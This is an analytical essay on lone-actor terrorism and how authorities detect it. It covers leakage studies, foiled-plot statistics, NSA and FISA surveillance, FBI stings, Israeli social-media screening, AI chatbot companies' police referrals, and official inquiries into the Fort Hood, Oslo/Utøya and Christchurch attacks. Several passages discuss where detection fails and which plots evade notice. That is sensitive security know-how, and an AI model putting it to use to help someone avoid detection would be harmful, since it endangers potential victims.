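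The finding about concrete help depends on who is in the sample. One example is Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people. Terry Nichols helped him rent storage space and obtain and build the explosives. Under the usual definition, which rules out direct support, McVeigh was not a lone actor. Excluding everyone who had such help would leave more than two-thirds of the sample, whose ties to others were mostly social or ideological.

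Those ties are often weak. Ellis and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the CLAT perpetrators had never been active in an extremist group. Only 15% had a recent link to a group that advocated or condoned violence, the kind a security service is most likely to be watching. Perpetrators who were active on social media mostly read, shared and commented, and seldom used it to form relationships. Gill and his co-authors found more contact in their sample, where more than half had dealt personally with members of radical networks and another 35% had contact with radical circles through digital media.

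Individual life histories help to reconcile these results. *Scattered Attacks*, by Malthaner, O'Connor and Lindekilde, draws on a study that traced the relationships of 30 lone actors over time. About half were or had been part of a radical circle. One of them, "Abdi", a Danish man of Somali origin, had fought for the militia al-Shabab, had to leave it after his arrest in Kenya, and withdrew from his old contacts in Denmark before deciding to attack on his own. The other half stayed on the edges of such circles. Some were too passive to join, some put others off by their poor social skills, and some were too erratic for militants to trust.

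For many of these people, acting alone was not a tactic for avoiding detection. Schuurman and colleagues describe a Polish man, Brunon Kwiecien, who seems to have planned an attack on parliament alone only after he failed to recruit others to a cell. Even failed recruitment attempts create links that investigators can find.

Old or weak ties are less useful to investigators, however. They may yield a name without showing that the person is dangerous, as happened with Mohammed Siddique Khan before the London bombings. A man who has left his group has also stopped talking to the people a security service is most likely to monitor.

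Other ties exist only in the attacker's mind, since he can admire a stranger and copy his manifesto without ever exchanging a message with him. CNA's *The Role of Extremist Communities in Radicalization* (2026) summarizes a study by Sandboe and Obaidi of three attackers, who struck on Utøya and in Bærum, both in Norway, and in Christchurch, New Zealand. The men followed other extremists closely, used the same symbols and slogans, and saw themselves as members of a wider community. Three cases chosen for their prominence can't show how common this is, but they show that an attacker can have a strong sense of belonging without accomplices.

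### Attacks that cluster without coordination

Lone attacks also spread without messages between attackers. Malthaner and colleagues find that 331 lone-actor incidents in Europe and North America came in waves. Islamic State-related lone attacks in Europe rose from 2014, peaked in 2017 and then declined, though they peaked in 2016 in Germany and Belgium. In Britain the peak was in 2017. Right-wing attacks on mosques and synagogues followed the 2019 Christchurch massacre. Most lone attackers come from jihadist or right-wing movements, and few from left-wing or separatist ones.

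They offer three explanations, which can operate together:

- **Parallel responses.** People with no connection to one another react to the same event, such as the arrival of large numbers of refugees in Germany in 2015.
- **Diffusion.** Ideas and methods of attack spread within a movement and from one movement to another.
- **Interactive coordination.** Attackers deliberately present their acts as a continuation of earlier ones, and together build up a campaign that nobody directs.

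Parallel responses are the simplest explanation but rarely a complete one. The Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad provoked lone attacks only after activists had spent a long time turning them into a symbol of injustice. The movement therefore influenced the timing and targets of the attacks, although it gave no orders. A security service might be more alert during such a wave, but it could not find the next attacker by tracing the last one's calls, because none of the three explanations requires the two to have spoken.

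### Whether to keep the category

If isolation is a matter of degree, a scale may describe it better than a category. CNA's researchers scored their 319 offenders on a scale of affiliation, following the approach of Randy Borum and his colleagues. They expected scores to cluster at the low and high ends if lone and group actors were two distinct types. The scores did not, which supports treating loneness as a continuum. CNA also found that offenders with low affiliation were more lethal.

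The case for keeping the lone-actor category is practical. CNA (2025) notes that in 2022 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged lone actors to be the most lethal domestic extremist threat, pointing to their ability to radicalize independently and get weapons easily. CNA also cites research that finds them harder to catch.

Groups can also restrain their members. An American study by Vitek, described by Penn State, found that members of formal extremist organizations were significantly less likely to commit a terrorist act, because the organizations want to keep them out of legal trouble. If that is right, someone who leaves a group may need more attention just as fewer of the group's communications mention them.

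Schuurman himself has continued to use the distinction. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, compared 45 lone actors with 58 group terrorists from 12 Western countries, counting only single individuals as lone actors. The lone actors were more isolated, appeared to have weaker social skills, had less experience of nonviolent activism and less criminal history, and began to radicalize later. Schuurman and Carthy think these differences could help authorities identify potential lone actors within a larger extremist movement. They also cite earlier research finding that lone actors' plots tend to be simpler and to reach the point of attack more often.

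The two sides are partly answering different questions, because affiliation describes a person's relationship to a movement, while the lone-actor category describes how many people are in on a plot. Mohammed Bouyeri, who murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, was a central figure in a jihadist group, so he would score high on affiliation, yet Schuurman and colleagues count him as a lone actor. His affiliation gave the authorities a reason to know who he was. But the number of participants matters more for network-based preemption, so a scale of affiliation can't replace that count, even if it describes lone actors' lives better.

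### What the samples leave out

Researchers chose nearly all these cases because an attack or an arrest had occurred, which distorts leakage rates. Suppose 60 of 100 plotters reveal their intent, and a third of those disclosures lead to an arrest. The other 80 plotters attack, and 40 of them had revealed their intent. A study of attacks alone, like the FBI's, would report a leakage rate of 50% instead of 60%. Including foiled plots would add the 20 arrested plotters, but neither design would include plotters whom a relative talked out of attacking.

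The datasets include only attackers, which is a larger problem for anyone trying to predict attacks. They show what share of attackers leaked, but a police officer with a tip needs to know what share of people who say such things go on to attack, and that cannot be calculated from attackers alone.

Hindsight affects what witnesses report. After an attack, investigators and journalists ask relatives whether they noticed anything, and a remark that once seemed like bluster then seems like a warning. Nobody conducts such interviews about people who never attacked. The FBI's finding that bystanders in all 52 cases had been concerned is especially vulnerable to hindsight bias. Relatives who fear blame or prosecution may also understate what they knew, so the bias can run in either direction.

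Most of the evidence is also second-hand. Schuurman and Carthy relied only on secondary sources, such as press reports and court verdicts, for 82% of their cases. Journalists write more about deadly attacks and unusual attackers, and courts concentrate on what bears on guilt. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* provides a partial check, since it studied British lone actors using material unavailable to the public. The vast majority had a grievance, a growing intent to act, increasing capability and some attack planning. This finding suggests the public record is not badly wrong about how attackers behave, but it is less helpful on leakage, because a person can prepare an attack without anyone nearby understanding what the preparations mean.

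Gaps in the record can also distort estimates of leakage. If no newspaper mentioned that an attacker had confided in a friend, a researcher may code the case as one without leakage. CNA's analysts filled in missing entries with the most common value for each variable, which overstates how common that value was. Suppose the records show whether 60 of 100 offenders leaked, and 24 of those 60 did. The most common answer is "no", so the other 40 are also coded "no", and the rate drops from 40% to 24%. If 36 of the 60 had leaked, the same method would have raised the rate from 60% to 76%.

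### Who hears about it

These problems make the exact rates unreliable. The evidence about who receives the information is also imperfect, but it is more directly relevant to stopping an attack. Ellis and colleagues found that religiously inspired lone actors leaked most often to friends or family (45% of cases). For right-wing lone actors the figure was only 18%, while 41% of their leakage appeared online. One of them told a far-right forum to watch television on Sunday because he would be "the star". The researchers found no link between leakage and mental health problems, or between leakage and age, though they had expected younger perpetrators to be more careless. They could seldom establish how long before the attack the leakage happened, so it is unclear how much of it left time to act.

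Attackers may leak out of inexperience or a desire for recognition. In the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Re-examining the lone-actor terrorist*, Schuurman considers the desire for recognition perhaps the most important reason. CNA's data are consistent with this. Hagy found that offenders who sought fame were about three times as likely as others to leak in the narrow sense, and those obsessed with mass violence about seven times as likely. If more attackers now want notoriety, as she believes, more of them may leak. But the data end in 2020 and exclude anyone under 18, so they omit many of the teenagers who worry European services today.

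Rose and Morrison looked most closely at what people leak, where and to whom, using court records on 31 people in the United States whom the Islamic State had inspired between 2014 and 2019. According to CNA's summary, 83.9% leaked in some form. They expressed support for the cause mostly in writing, online and to the general public. They revealed intent and specifics more often in speech, offline, to people they believed were co-conspirators or sympathizers. Software that scans public posts would therefore find many statements of belief but miss much of what points to an attack.

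That result supports traditional intelligence work, which is designed to find co-conspirators, less than it first seems to, because the sample includes members of pairs and trios, who had partners to talk to. Rose and Morrison also found a significant relationship between leakage and conversations with undercover FBI agents. People who talk freely may attract agents, and agents encourage people to talk, so these cases are weak evidence of what a lone plotter would have told anyone without an agent involved.

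An attacker who isn't looking for comrades may still talk about his plan, but to people whom no intelligence service has a reason to monitor. One lone actor in the CLAT database told his parents about his plan, and another told his ex-girlfriend and showed her the weapons in his bag. Contact chaining from a known extremist would have been unlikely to lead to either conversation. The authorities could learn of either plan in time only if the parents or the ex-girlfriend believed what they heard and reported it.

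## What records of foiled plots show about detection

Researchers who study foiled plots look at what first led the authorities to the plotter, such as a relative's call, an informant, an intercepted message or luck. Ellis and colleagues did this for the European lone actors in the CLAT database, excluding anyone whom the authorities identified during or immediately after an attack. In the remaining cases, 88% of interventions against religiously inspired plotters were intelligence-led, while 40% of those against right-wing plotters involved chance, either because police were investigating a different offense or because the plotter set off a device by accident.

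Some of the chance discoveries were very unlikely. One man injured himself so badly while testing a device that he was airlifted to hospital, where his injuries aroused suspicion. Officers arrested another for urinating on a train platform. Police discovered a third man's bomb-making when they searched his home for child pornography.

The intelligence services may have stopped similar shares of religiously inspired and right-wing plots, although Ellis and colleagues suggest that the services may be better attuned to religiously inspired plotters. Only 25% of the religiously inspired plots ended before an attack, compared with 45% of the right-wing plots. If 88% of that 25% were intelligence-led, intelligence work stopped about 22% of all religiously inspired plots. Chance discoveries ended 18% of all right-wing plots. That leaves 27% that intelligence work could have stopped, though some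 of those may have come from tips or routine policing. These percentages are based on small numbers, since only 26 of the 98 plots in the database ended before an attack.

The term "intelligence-led" also leaves the first clue largely unspecified. An intelligence operation may begin with a suspect's phone records or with a tip from a worried father, and only the first is network-based preemption.

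### Where the first clue came from

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) looked for the first clue in 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, 68 of which the authorities had foiled. In more than 80% of the foiled plots, the first clue came from law enforcement or the public. "Law enforcement" here includes both FBI investigations and officers who came across a plot while working on an ordinary crime, so the figure doesn't measure public vigilance alone, though it is often cited as evidence for it. In 2005, for example, police investigating a series of gas station robberies in Torrance, California, discovered that the robbers were raising money for attacks.

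Dahl (2011), in *The Plots That Failed*, studied 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over about 25 years. He found that specific information about particular people usually stopped the plots, and that it often came from informants, undercover officers or members of the public. Broad warnings and clever analysis mattered much less, although many critics after September 11 blamed intelligence analysts for failing to "connect the dots" between scattered reports.

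Those sources can expose a lone plotter as well as a group. In two cases from 2011, the plotter had no accomplice who could inform on him but had to buy things from strangers. A chemical supplier in North Carolina reported a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas who was planning a bombing. A gun shop employee in Killeen, Texas, called the police about Naser Jason Abdo, a soldier who was absent without leave and planned to attack troops from Fort Hood.

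### Whether loners get through more often

The CLAT database includes pairs and trios, so it allows a rough comparison by size.

| Plotters | Plots | Attacks launched | Share not launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 60 | 24% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 14% |

In the link model, plots become easier to detect with each added member. The results for individuals and pairs fit this, but those for trios do not. Pairs and trios together failed to launch 37% of their plots, compared with 24% for individuals, but with only 19 plots by pairs or trios, that gap could easily be due to chance. The database also omits larger groups, where the model predicts the greatest difference. Strom and colleagues included larger groups and found that plots by single actors were nearly twice as likely to be carried out as plots by groups. That is better evidence that loners have an advantage, though it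 comes from one country and only 18 executed plots.

The choice of weapon seems to matter at least as much. In the CLAT data, plotters carried out 92% of plots with blades and all of the identified firearms plots, but only 45% of those with explosives. Ellis and colleagues point out that explosives are hard to obtain or make without detection, and that attacks with guns and knives take less time to plan. Part of the gap may also come from how cases enter the record. Bomb-making equipment is itself evidence of a plot, but a kitchen knife is not, even if its owner privately intends to attack someone with it. Early arrests for knife plots may therefore be missing from the database because nobody could show that there was a plot.

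The authorities also prevented 18% of attacks planned by people with military training or experience, compared with 36% for people without either. The researchers suggest that training may have helped these plotters avoid attention, but could not establish the cause of the difference.

### What counts as a foiled plot

Authorities stopped 80% of the jihadist plots in Kaplan's American data, but only 27% of the plots in the CLAT data ended before an attack. American investigators may have been more effective, but the two samples are also very different. Kaplan worked largely from prosecutions, some of which followed undercover operations, while CLAT's European researchers included attacks that others might have recorded as hate crimes.

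Every such rate depends on what is missing from the public record. Ellis and colleagues warn that many plots never become public, especially if the plotters abandoned them or the authorities intervened early. A security service may deport a suspect or charge him with fraud without ever mentioning terrorism. Conversely, some recorded plots may have been only talk. Prosecutors and journalists can describe an angry man's fantasies as a plot, and officials have an incentive to count the case as a success.

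Suppose the record shows ten attacks and ten foiled plots, so the authorities appear to have stopped half of all plots. If they also stopped ten more in secret, the true rate is 67%. If they stopped none in secret and five of the ten foiled plots were only talk, the true rate is 33%. None of these figures includes people who never started plotting because they might be caught.

These errors probably affect records of groups and loners differently. Services watch organizations more closely, so they may have foiled more group plots that were never made public. Mistaking talk for a plot is more of a problem with loners. Two people who agree on a target have already done something that can support a conspiracy charge, but one person's remarks leave much more room for doubt about whether he meant them.

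### What telephone records contributed

The American telephone-records program provides a more direct test of contact chaining. Until 2015 the NSA collected records of most domestic calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and searched them for suspects' contacts. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the program, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that NSA surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist events around the world. That October he agreed at a Senate hearing that only 13 of them had a connection to the United States. The 54 also included cases from a separate program, Section 702, which targets the communications of foreigners abroad. The agency's deputy director could name only one case in which the domestic telephone records had been close to decisive.

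In that case Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabab in Somalia. He was not planning an attack.

*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), a review for the research organization New America, examined the cases of 225 people whom the United States had charged with jihadist terrorism since September 11. The NSA's domestic telephone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the investigations, or four cases. Surveillance under Section 702 accounted for 4.4%, while informants, tips from communities and families, and ordinary targeted investigations accounted for far more. The researchers could not determine how more than a quarter of the cases began, so secret surveillance could have contributed to some of those.

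The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified files, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Its January 2014 report found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot. A majority of its members recommended ending the program.

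The agencies made a serious case that investigators need to rule out connections as well as find them. After an attack, a search that finds no accomplices lets them assign people elsewhere, a benefit that a count of foiled plots leaves out. Rachel Brand, one of two dissenting board members, compared the program to preparation for a rare emergency, in which the ability to search several companies' records quickly could be critical. Officials also argued that the program could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar in San Diego before September 11. The board's majority replied that the agencies already had enough information to look for him and had failed to share it.

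In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with the two-hop system. The board reported in 2020 that this program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. In one case the bureau looked into a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA shut the program down in 2019, after technical problems caused the agency to receive records it was not entitled to.

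This is a poor record, but it does not discredit contact chaining in general. Investigators could already obtain a known suspect's call records by other legal means, so the record reflects only what these programs added to the information the FBI was already getting. The board was much more favorable to Section 702 in a separate July 2014 report, which reviewed roughly 30 cases in which information collected under that law had first identified unknown terrorist operatives or plots. Much of that success depended on people communicating with someone abroad whom the NSA was already watching, which a lone actor has no need to do.

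### A surveillance law for lone wolves

In 2004 Congress tried to adapt surveillance law to suspects without a known organization. This followed the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whose flight school in Minnesota had reported him to the FBI in August 2001. Agents arrested him on an immigration charge and wanted to search his laptop. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying inside the United States, required evidence that a target was the agent of a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. FBI headquarters did not believe it could show this and never asked the court for permission.

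The new provision let the court treat a foreigner who was engaged in international terrorism, or preparing for it, as an agent of a foreign power even without evidence of ties to a group. It did not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. The government still had to show probable cause that the person was involved in terrorism.

The Justice Department repeatedly told Congress that it had never used the "lone wolf" surveillance power, and it still had not by late 2019. Officials nevertheless asked lawmakers to keep it, because investigators might one day find a foreigner who had broken with a terrorist group or never joined one. The power expired in March 2020, along with other surveillance powers, when Congress failed to renew them.

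Zacarias Moussaoui was a poor model for the "lone wolf" provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, since he belonged to al-Qaeda. Senators Patrick Leahy, Charles Grassley and Arlen Specter argued in 2003 that the FBI had misunderstood the existing standard and could have sought a warrant without changing the law. The provision also excluded citizens and permanent residents, who account for most lone attackers in the United States. It removed a legal obstacle to watching a lone suspect but didn't help investigators find one, because they needed strong evidence of terrorism before they could use it. By that point, they could often get an ordinary criminal warrant.

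### Informants and stings

A lone actor who seeks help may unknowingly approach an undercover agent. Ellis and colleagues report that one lone actor in the CLAT database revealed details of his attack to somebody he was trying to recruit. Extremist groups recognize this risk. Ellis and Pantucci note that in 2014 the Islamic State's magazine *Dabiq* told supporters that attacks were more likely to succeed if they involved fewer people and less discussion beforehand.

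The case of Mohamed Osman Mohamud shows how a sting works. In 2009 his father told the FBI that he feared his son, a teenager in Oregon, was becoming radicalized. Mohamud had also exchanged emails with a suspected extremist overseas and tried to contact another. In 2010 undercover agents posing as al-Qaeda members met him and asked what he would do for the cause, offering choices from prayer to martyrdom. He chose to carry out a bombing. The agents supplied a fake bomb, which he tried to set off that November at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland. A jury convicted him.

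Agents have a legal reason to let a sting continue until the suspect presses the button on a fake bomb. Under American federal law, a suspect cannot form a conspiracy solely with government agents, because the agents do not really agree to commit the crime. Prosecutors of a lone suspect therefore often need to prove an attempt, and pressing the button is very clear evidence of one.

Critics say the FBI creates some of the plots it then claims to have stopped. *Illusion of Justice* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, found that nearly half of federal terrorism convictions since September 11 came from cases involving informants. In one of its examples, an informant offered James Cromitie, a poor man in Newburgh, New York, up to $250,000 and encouraged him to find helpers. Cromitie recruited three men. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, said that only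 the government could have made a terrorist out of him. But she upheld his conviction, because an entrapment defense fails under American law if the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime, and the jury had found that he was.

The FBI answers that it cannot safely leave such people alone. Someone who asks strangers for a bomb may eventually meet a person who can supply one, and most people would refuse to attack a crowd whatever an agent offered them. This argument is strongest when the suspect proposed an attack before any agent suggested one. It is much weaker in Cromitie's case, where the government provided the money and the weapons and pressed him for months.

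Stings are hard to use as a measure of detection because nobody can observe what the suspect would have done without one. He might have found real help, attacked with a simpler weapon or lost interest. If stings mainly catch people who want comrades or advanced weapons, then however many convictions they produce, they may do little against the loner who wants neither.

### Israeli screening of social media

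After a wave of stabbings, shootings and car-rammings by Palestinians began in October 2015, Israel's security services started screening social media for people who resembled earlier attackers. Most of the attackers in this wave had no orders from an organization, so the usual work of recruiting agents inside armed groups gave little warning. The services looked for signs such as praise for "martyrs" and the recent death of a relative or friend. They warned some of the people they found, or their parents, and arrested others.

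In April 2017 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that Israel's security services had identified about 2,200 Palestinians at various stages of planning an attack. Israeli forces had arrested more than 400 of them and given the names of about 400 others to the Palestinian Authority's security forces. In June 2017 Nadav Argaman, the head of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, said it had found more than 2,000 potential lone attackers since the start of 2016. Attacks declined after the first months of 2016.

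Screening is more promising in such conditions than in a country where attackers are extremely rare. Suppose that 300 of one million young people are planning attacks. The test from the earlier example would flag 270 of them and about 10,000 harmless people. One in 38 people flagged would be planning an attack, compared with one in 5,600 when the test covered a whole country.

The Israeli figures don't show how well the screening worked. They omit how many people the software flagged and officers then dismissed, and how many attackers it missed. Nor do they show how many of the 2,200 would have attacked. A person who did nothing after a warning could have been deterred or could have been a false positive. Israel also changed its policing and military deployment during the same period, and the Palestinian Authority made its own arrests, so the decline in attacks cannot be credited to screening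 alone.

In October 2017 Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software mistranslated his post. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning", which the software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". According to *Haaretz*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and police released him after several hours. In the West Bank, Israel has powers, including detention without trial, that would be unlawful in many other countries. These powers let it act on weaker evidence, so it stops more possible attackers but also detains more harmless people.

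### Chatbot companies as a source of tips

Someone who confides in no one may still write to a chatbot, and the company that runs it may have a record of the conversation. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to do so.

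OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent plans in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems flag worrying content or behavior, and trained staff then read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

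An attack in Canada showed how much depends on the decision whether to tell the police. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy explained that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules then required for a referral, so the company did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

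OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, method and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, then asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

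British Columbia gives a different account of the decision in a lawsuit filed in California in September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. "One telephone call to the RCMP [the national police] could have prevented the tragedy," the province claims in the filing. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court had tested these claims. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

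Even if the allegation is true, it would show only that the reviewers recognized a danger, not that a call would have stopped the attack. The effect of a call would have depended on what the police could lawfully have done eight months before the attack and on what the messages contained. The province had asked for the conversations, and OpenAI had refused. The company has since lost an attempt to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

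The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against lowering the threshold for reports to the police, because this would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would expose some harmless people to police investigations. The same duty could spread to emails, text messages and files stored online. He accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but thinks the company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He would start by requiring companies to publish their rules and the number of reports they make. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic in Ottawa, says the law does not specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behavior, and that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not change this.

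Suppose a company's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack. Under a strict threshold, the company refers 200 accounts to the police, including four of the ten. Under a looser one, it refers 5,000, including nine. The police would then have to assess 4,800 more people to reach five more attackers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly they can rule someone out and on what happens to the people they investigate.

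OpenAI has not published the figures needed to make this calculation for ChatGPT. It made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). To show whether the referrals help, the report would need to include how many accounts reviewers examined, what the police found when they followed up, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT but were never reported by OpenAI.

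## What official inquiries found after four attacks

Databases of attackers reduce each case to a few coded answers, such as whether the person revealed their intent to others. Official inquiries can examine a single case in much more depth because their members can question the officers involved and read files that researchers never see. They can establish who received each warning and how long they held it. Inquiries in the United States, Norway, New Zealand and Britain did this after four attacks by people acting alone, and they differed widely on whether anyone could have stopped the attacker.

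### Fort Hood, 2009

Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, on November 5, 2009. He had no accomplices, but he had sent messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, an extremist cleric who promoted individual attacks. The FBI's San Diego office was investigating al-Awlaki and had intercepted the messages. The Webster Commission, led by former FBI director William Webster, reconstructed what the bureau did with them.

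In his first message, in December 2008, Hasan asked whether a Muslim in the American military who attacked fellow soldiers would count as a martyr. Investigators in San Diego found an officer of that name at the Walter Reed medical center in Washington. His military record described him as a "Comm Officer", short for commissioned officer, but a task force member took it to mean communications officer. The San Diego agent feared that a communications officer might see an intelligence report about himself, so he did not circulate one to the military. On January 7, 2009, he sent the FBI's Washington office a routine lead containing Hasan's first two messages and left that office to decide what to do.

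A supervisor in Washington took almost 50 days to read the lead and assign it. The investigator who received it, on loan from the Defense Department, opened it 90 days later, on the day the work was due, and finished within four hours. Hasan's personnel file contained praise for his research on Islam and military service and showed that he had been promoted to major ten days earlier. The investigator concluded that the messages were part of this research. He and his supervisor decided not to interview Hasan or call his commanders, partly to protect Hasan's career and partly because an interview might reveal that the FBI was reading al-Awlaki's mail. The commission found the second reason unpersuasive, because an agent could have used a pretext, such as asking Hasan for his views on radicalization.

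The personnel file was misleading because it left out the records of Hasan's program directors, who had ranked him in the bottom quarter and placed him on probation. Those records stayed with his local command, where the investigator could not see them. The investigator also did not know that the FBI had a database of the intercepted messages. By then Hasan had sent al-Awlaki about a dozen more, some of them offering money, and al-Awlaki had replied twice. Washington nevertheless told San Diego that Hasan's messages were still unanswered. The Washington supervisor later said that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages.

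The two people reading al-Awlaki's communications in San Diego had seen every message but never connected the later ones with the lead. Their software could not automatically link a new message to an older one from the same sender. By mid-June 2009 they had reviewed more than 20,000 documents, including 18 messages between Hasan and al-Awlaki. In one, Hasan wrote that an argument for suicide bombing made sense to him. The agent marked it as of no interest because he thought Hasan was describing somebody else's opinion.

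The San Diego office considered the Washington office's assessment of Hasan "slim" and asked why Washington had gone no further. A San Diego officer recalled being told in a call that Washington "doesn't go out and interview every Muslim guy who visits extremist websites". The Washington investigator did not remember the call. Each office believed the other was responsible for Hasan, and neither took the dispute to headquarters.

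Investigators using network-based preemption had therefore found Hasan in direct contact with a known extremist almost 11 months before his attack. As with two of the July 7 bombers, they saw the link but misjudged what it meant. Behavioral threat assessment was the most promising defense, since the Army knew about Hasan's conduct at work and the FBI knew about his messages, but nobody combined the information. A Senate committee's investigation reported in 2011 that an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb".

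Even a good assessment might not have found a plot. Hasan bought one of his pistols on July 31, two months after the Washington assessment, and learned only in October that the Army would send him to Afghanistan. By Kaplan's estimate, his plot could have begun as late as the end of July. The commission also read the 184 surviving emails from his main private account for the two weeks before the attack and found nothing that would have revealed imminent violence. It declined to guess whether different decisions would have prevented the shooting. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim than that of an intelligence panel that reported in 2010, which found missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds" of detecting him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

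### Norway, 2011

On July 22, 2011, Anders Breivik killed eight people with a van bomb in Oslo's government quarter. He then went to the island of Utøya and shot dead 69 more, many of them teenagers at a political youth camp. The 22 July Commission, led by the lawyer Alexandra Bech Gjørv, reported in August 2012 on what the authorities had known and how they had responded.

Customs officers had given Breivik's name to the Norwegian security service, PST, before the attack. He was on a list of people who had bought from a Polish supplier, which customs sent to PST as part of an international effort to track chemicals that could be used in bombs. His order was worth about 120 kroner ($20). The tip went unexamined for months, and nobody had looked into him by the time he attacked. Janne Kristiansen, who headed PST, argued soon afterward that even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could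 not have discovered him.

The commission concluded that PST could have become aware of Breivik if it had worked better and looked more broadly, but found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted the attacks. That seems fair, because an officer who followed up the order would have found a man with no relevant criminal record, some legally owned guns and a history of hostile posts about Islam. This might have justified a closer look, but it was far from evidence of a bomb plot.

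The commission was much firmer about the government quarter, finding that the authorities could have prevented the bombing there by carrying out security measures they had already adopted. In 2004, security advisers had recommended closing the street through the quarter to ordinary traffic. The government agreed, but the plan moved slowly through the ministries and the city's planning process. Seven years later the street was still open, so Breivik was able to park his van beside the main government building.

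That finding applies only to the attack on the government building. Most of Breivik's victims died on Utøya, which the barriers would not have protected. If he had been unable to reach the building, he might have chosen another target in Oslo or gone straight to the island.

The police also had a chance to stop Breivik in the almost two hours between the bomb and the first shots on Utøya. About ten minutes after the explosion, a passerby called the police, described an armed man in uniform and gave his car's registration number. An operator wrote this down, but the note lay in the operations center for about 20 minutes before anyone followed it up, and the police were slow to issue a national alert. The commission concluded that they could have stopped him sooner. Unlike the customs tip, the passerby's call needed little interpretation, because an attack was already under way.

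### Christchurch, 2019

An Australian man living in New Zealand killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on March 15, 2019. The Royal Commission of Inquiry, which reported in December 2020, found no plausible way the authorities could have detected his preparations except by chance. The only information the authorities had that should have alerted them was an email he sent to politicians, the media and others about eight minutes before he began shooting.

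That finding deserves testing because the attacker had left other traces. In July 2018 a Dunedin hospital treated him for an injury from an accidental gunshot at home. He had posted in far-right groups online, given money to far-right organizations abroad, and exchanged emails with Martin Sellner, an Austrian activist, after donating 1,500 euros to him. His mother had become worried about his mental health and racist views. Members of his rifle club saw him practice, and shops sold him guns and large amounts of ammunition.

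No single person or agency knew all this, and most of it was legal. The hospital had no duty to tell the police about the accident. If it had told them, officers visiting the house would have met a licensed gun owner who had been careless, although they might have asked why he kept so much ammunition. His emails with Sellner linked him to a prominent extremist, but an intelligence service tracing Sellner's contacts would also have found his other donors and correspondents. Identifying the attacker would have been only the first step, as the FBI's handling of Hasan's messages illustrates.

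The finding is therefore convincing as a description of what the agencies could have done with the rules and information they had, but less so as a general claim that such an attacker is undetectable. What counts as chance depends on the rules. If doctors had to report every gunshot injury, as the commission recommended, a police visit after an accident would be routine. The attacker's mother could also have told the authorities about her worries, though she lived in another country and would have had to report her own son for his opinions.

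The commission criticized the police most directly over the attacker's gun license, which they granted in November 2017, months after he moved to New Zealand. Applicants needed referees who could vouch for their character, preferably including a close relative. He first offered his sister, but she lived in Australia, so he gave the police a friend he knew mainly through online gaming. The other referee was the friend's parent. The commission concluded that the police had not run the licensing system to the required standard. It also criticized gaps in the law on semi-automatic weapons.

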